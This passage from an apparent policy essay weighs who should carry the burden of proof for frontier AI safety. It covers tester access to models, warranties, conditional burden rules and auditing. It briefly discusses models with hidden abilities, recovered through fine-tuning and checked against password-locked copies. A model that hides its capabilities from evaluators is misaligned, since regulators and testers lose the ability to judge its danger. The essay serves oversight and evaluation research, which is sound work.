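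When these conditions hold, a developer's silence is stronger evidence of danger. Suppose outside checking raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 that the developer of a safe model has convincing evidence of its safety. By the earlier calculation, silence would then raise the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 38%, rather than to 24%.

Grossman also considers qualities that a seller cannot easily prove, such as how well a car is built. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead, and a buyer will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could promise to withdraw a model and pay a fixed sum if outsiders demonstrated a specified capability within a year. That promise would be easier to verify than a general promise of safety, and the developer could afford it. A warranty against a catastrophe would be much less credible, since the company might be unable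 to pay.

Outside access therefore strengthens the case for requiring developers to produce and disclose evidence, but it strengthens the case for deciding uncertain results against them only when they could have resolved the uncertainty.

### Which parts of the information advantage remain

The four positions partly disagree because "access" can remove one advantage and leave another untouched:

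| Developer's advantage | What removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Having the model | Queries, fine-tuning and white-box access to the exact version | Nothing important for that version |
| Elicitation skill | Practice, good tools and advice from the developer's staff | A gap that varies by model |
| Training records and internal results | Full reports, transcripts and details of the training data | Better knowledge of which records matter |
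| Tacit knowledge | Interviews and work alongside staff | Probably much of it |
| Computing power | Public funding or free use of the developer's computers | The developer's larger supply |
| Earlier information | Checkpoints and results during training | Plans for the next model |
| Control over versions | Final-version tests, fingerprints and a duty to report changes | The power to decide what changes next |

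Lasting access to the model removes almost all of the advantage a developer gets from possessing it. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping a model accessible after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat earlier tests. Otherwise, a developer could answer a worrying result by saying that the model no longer exists.

Elicitation skill is the most uncertain part. The developer's lead in this skill may have been modest for gpt-oss, but nobody has measured it for the newest closed models. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies might carry tacit knowledge from one to another. This is a commercial risk, but it also suggests that experienced outsiders can learn much of what insiders know.

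Testers need separate access to records because, even with every activation, they may not know how the company will set up the finished product. Charnock and colleagues recommend that testers see at least the product's system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, and the tools the model can use. For closer scrutiny, they would add the software that manages the model's work as an agent, since this software can change performance a great deal even if the model stays the same.

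Developers have more computing power than outside testers and learn about their models earlier. Those advantages are reasons to make developers fund outside tests and give testers access to checkpoints during training, but not to rule against developers when the results are uncertain. Developers also control changes to their models, which justifies a lasting duty to report those changes, even if a regulator has a copy of the current weights.

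The table leaves out abilities that no one can detect, because the developer has no advantage over outsiders in finding them. Only the harm from a mistaken release could therefore justify counting these abilities against the developer.

### Moving the burden only after adequate access

A conditional rule could leave the burden on the developer until outsiders have had a fair chance to find the danger. The developer would have to provide:

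- a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, unfiltered fine-tuning and full internal test reports;
- at least 20 business days, most of which testers could spend on an early checkpoint;
- the final version for a short repeat of the tests, with a signed list of changes.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the decision. They consider their lowest level suitable for minor updates, the middle level for large jumps in capability, and the highest, with white-box access, for cases such as a release that depends on the result. A release under a conditional rule is such a case, so the highest level would be suitable. Until such access becomes routine, the list above is a reasonable minimum, because fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability in many of the experiments.

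The rule would give developers a reason to offer good access and would protect them from open-ended demands. Like the American tax rule, it would probably cause disputes over what counts as cooperation. Someone other than the developer or the tester should settle these disputes quickly.

A larger problem is that the conditions measure the effort put into testing rather than how often the test detects dangerous models. A developer could provide everything on the list and the test might still catch only half of them. If the regulator then had to prove danger, models with an 11.6% chance of being dangerous would go on sale. The rule should therefore also require evidence that the testers' methods work, such as results from a trial on a password-locked copy of the model.

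The size of the shift also matters. Before the conditions are met, the developer might have to show that the chance of danger is below 5%. If the regulator afterwards had to show that it was above 50%, a modest improvement in access would have relaxed the standard tenfold. A smaller, safer shift would keep the 5% limit but require the regulator to give a specific reason for further delay, such as an unexplained result or an untested tool. The developer would then have to answer it.

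Demougin and Fluet's model of courts offers some support for this approach. In the model, a passive court may need a fixed burden rule. Without one, everyone may come to expect defendants to win on limited evidence, so plaintiffs with limited evidence do not sue and defendants never have to present more. A more active judge can avoid this by announcing during the case who will lose if no further evidence arrives. A regulator with its own testers could do the same several weeks before a planned release.

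Nobody can yet measure accurately how reliably tests detect dangerous capabilities. If a regulator could, it would not need a conditional rule. It could keep one limit and calculate the remaining chance of danger, and better access would automatically help the developer. Fixed conditions are cruder, but a developer can plan for them and a regulator can check whether the developer has met them.

The rule also has to cover an institute that receives good access but lacks the staff to use it. The developer should not have to wait indefinitely because a public institute is underfunded. It could instead use an accredited private auditor, under standard terms that stop it from shopping for a lenient one, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under a conditional rule, the full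 burden would return to the developer if it retrained the model, added a powerful new tool or weakened a safeguard.

Regulators could try the rule before relying on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that governments might at first require developers to submit safety cases without gaining the power to block releases. During the trial, a regulator could record which models it would have cleared, then check whether anyone found a missed capability after release. A few years of results would be a better basis for setting the conditions than the invented detection rates in the example, though they would not reveal every danger.
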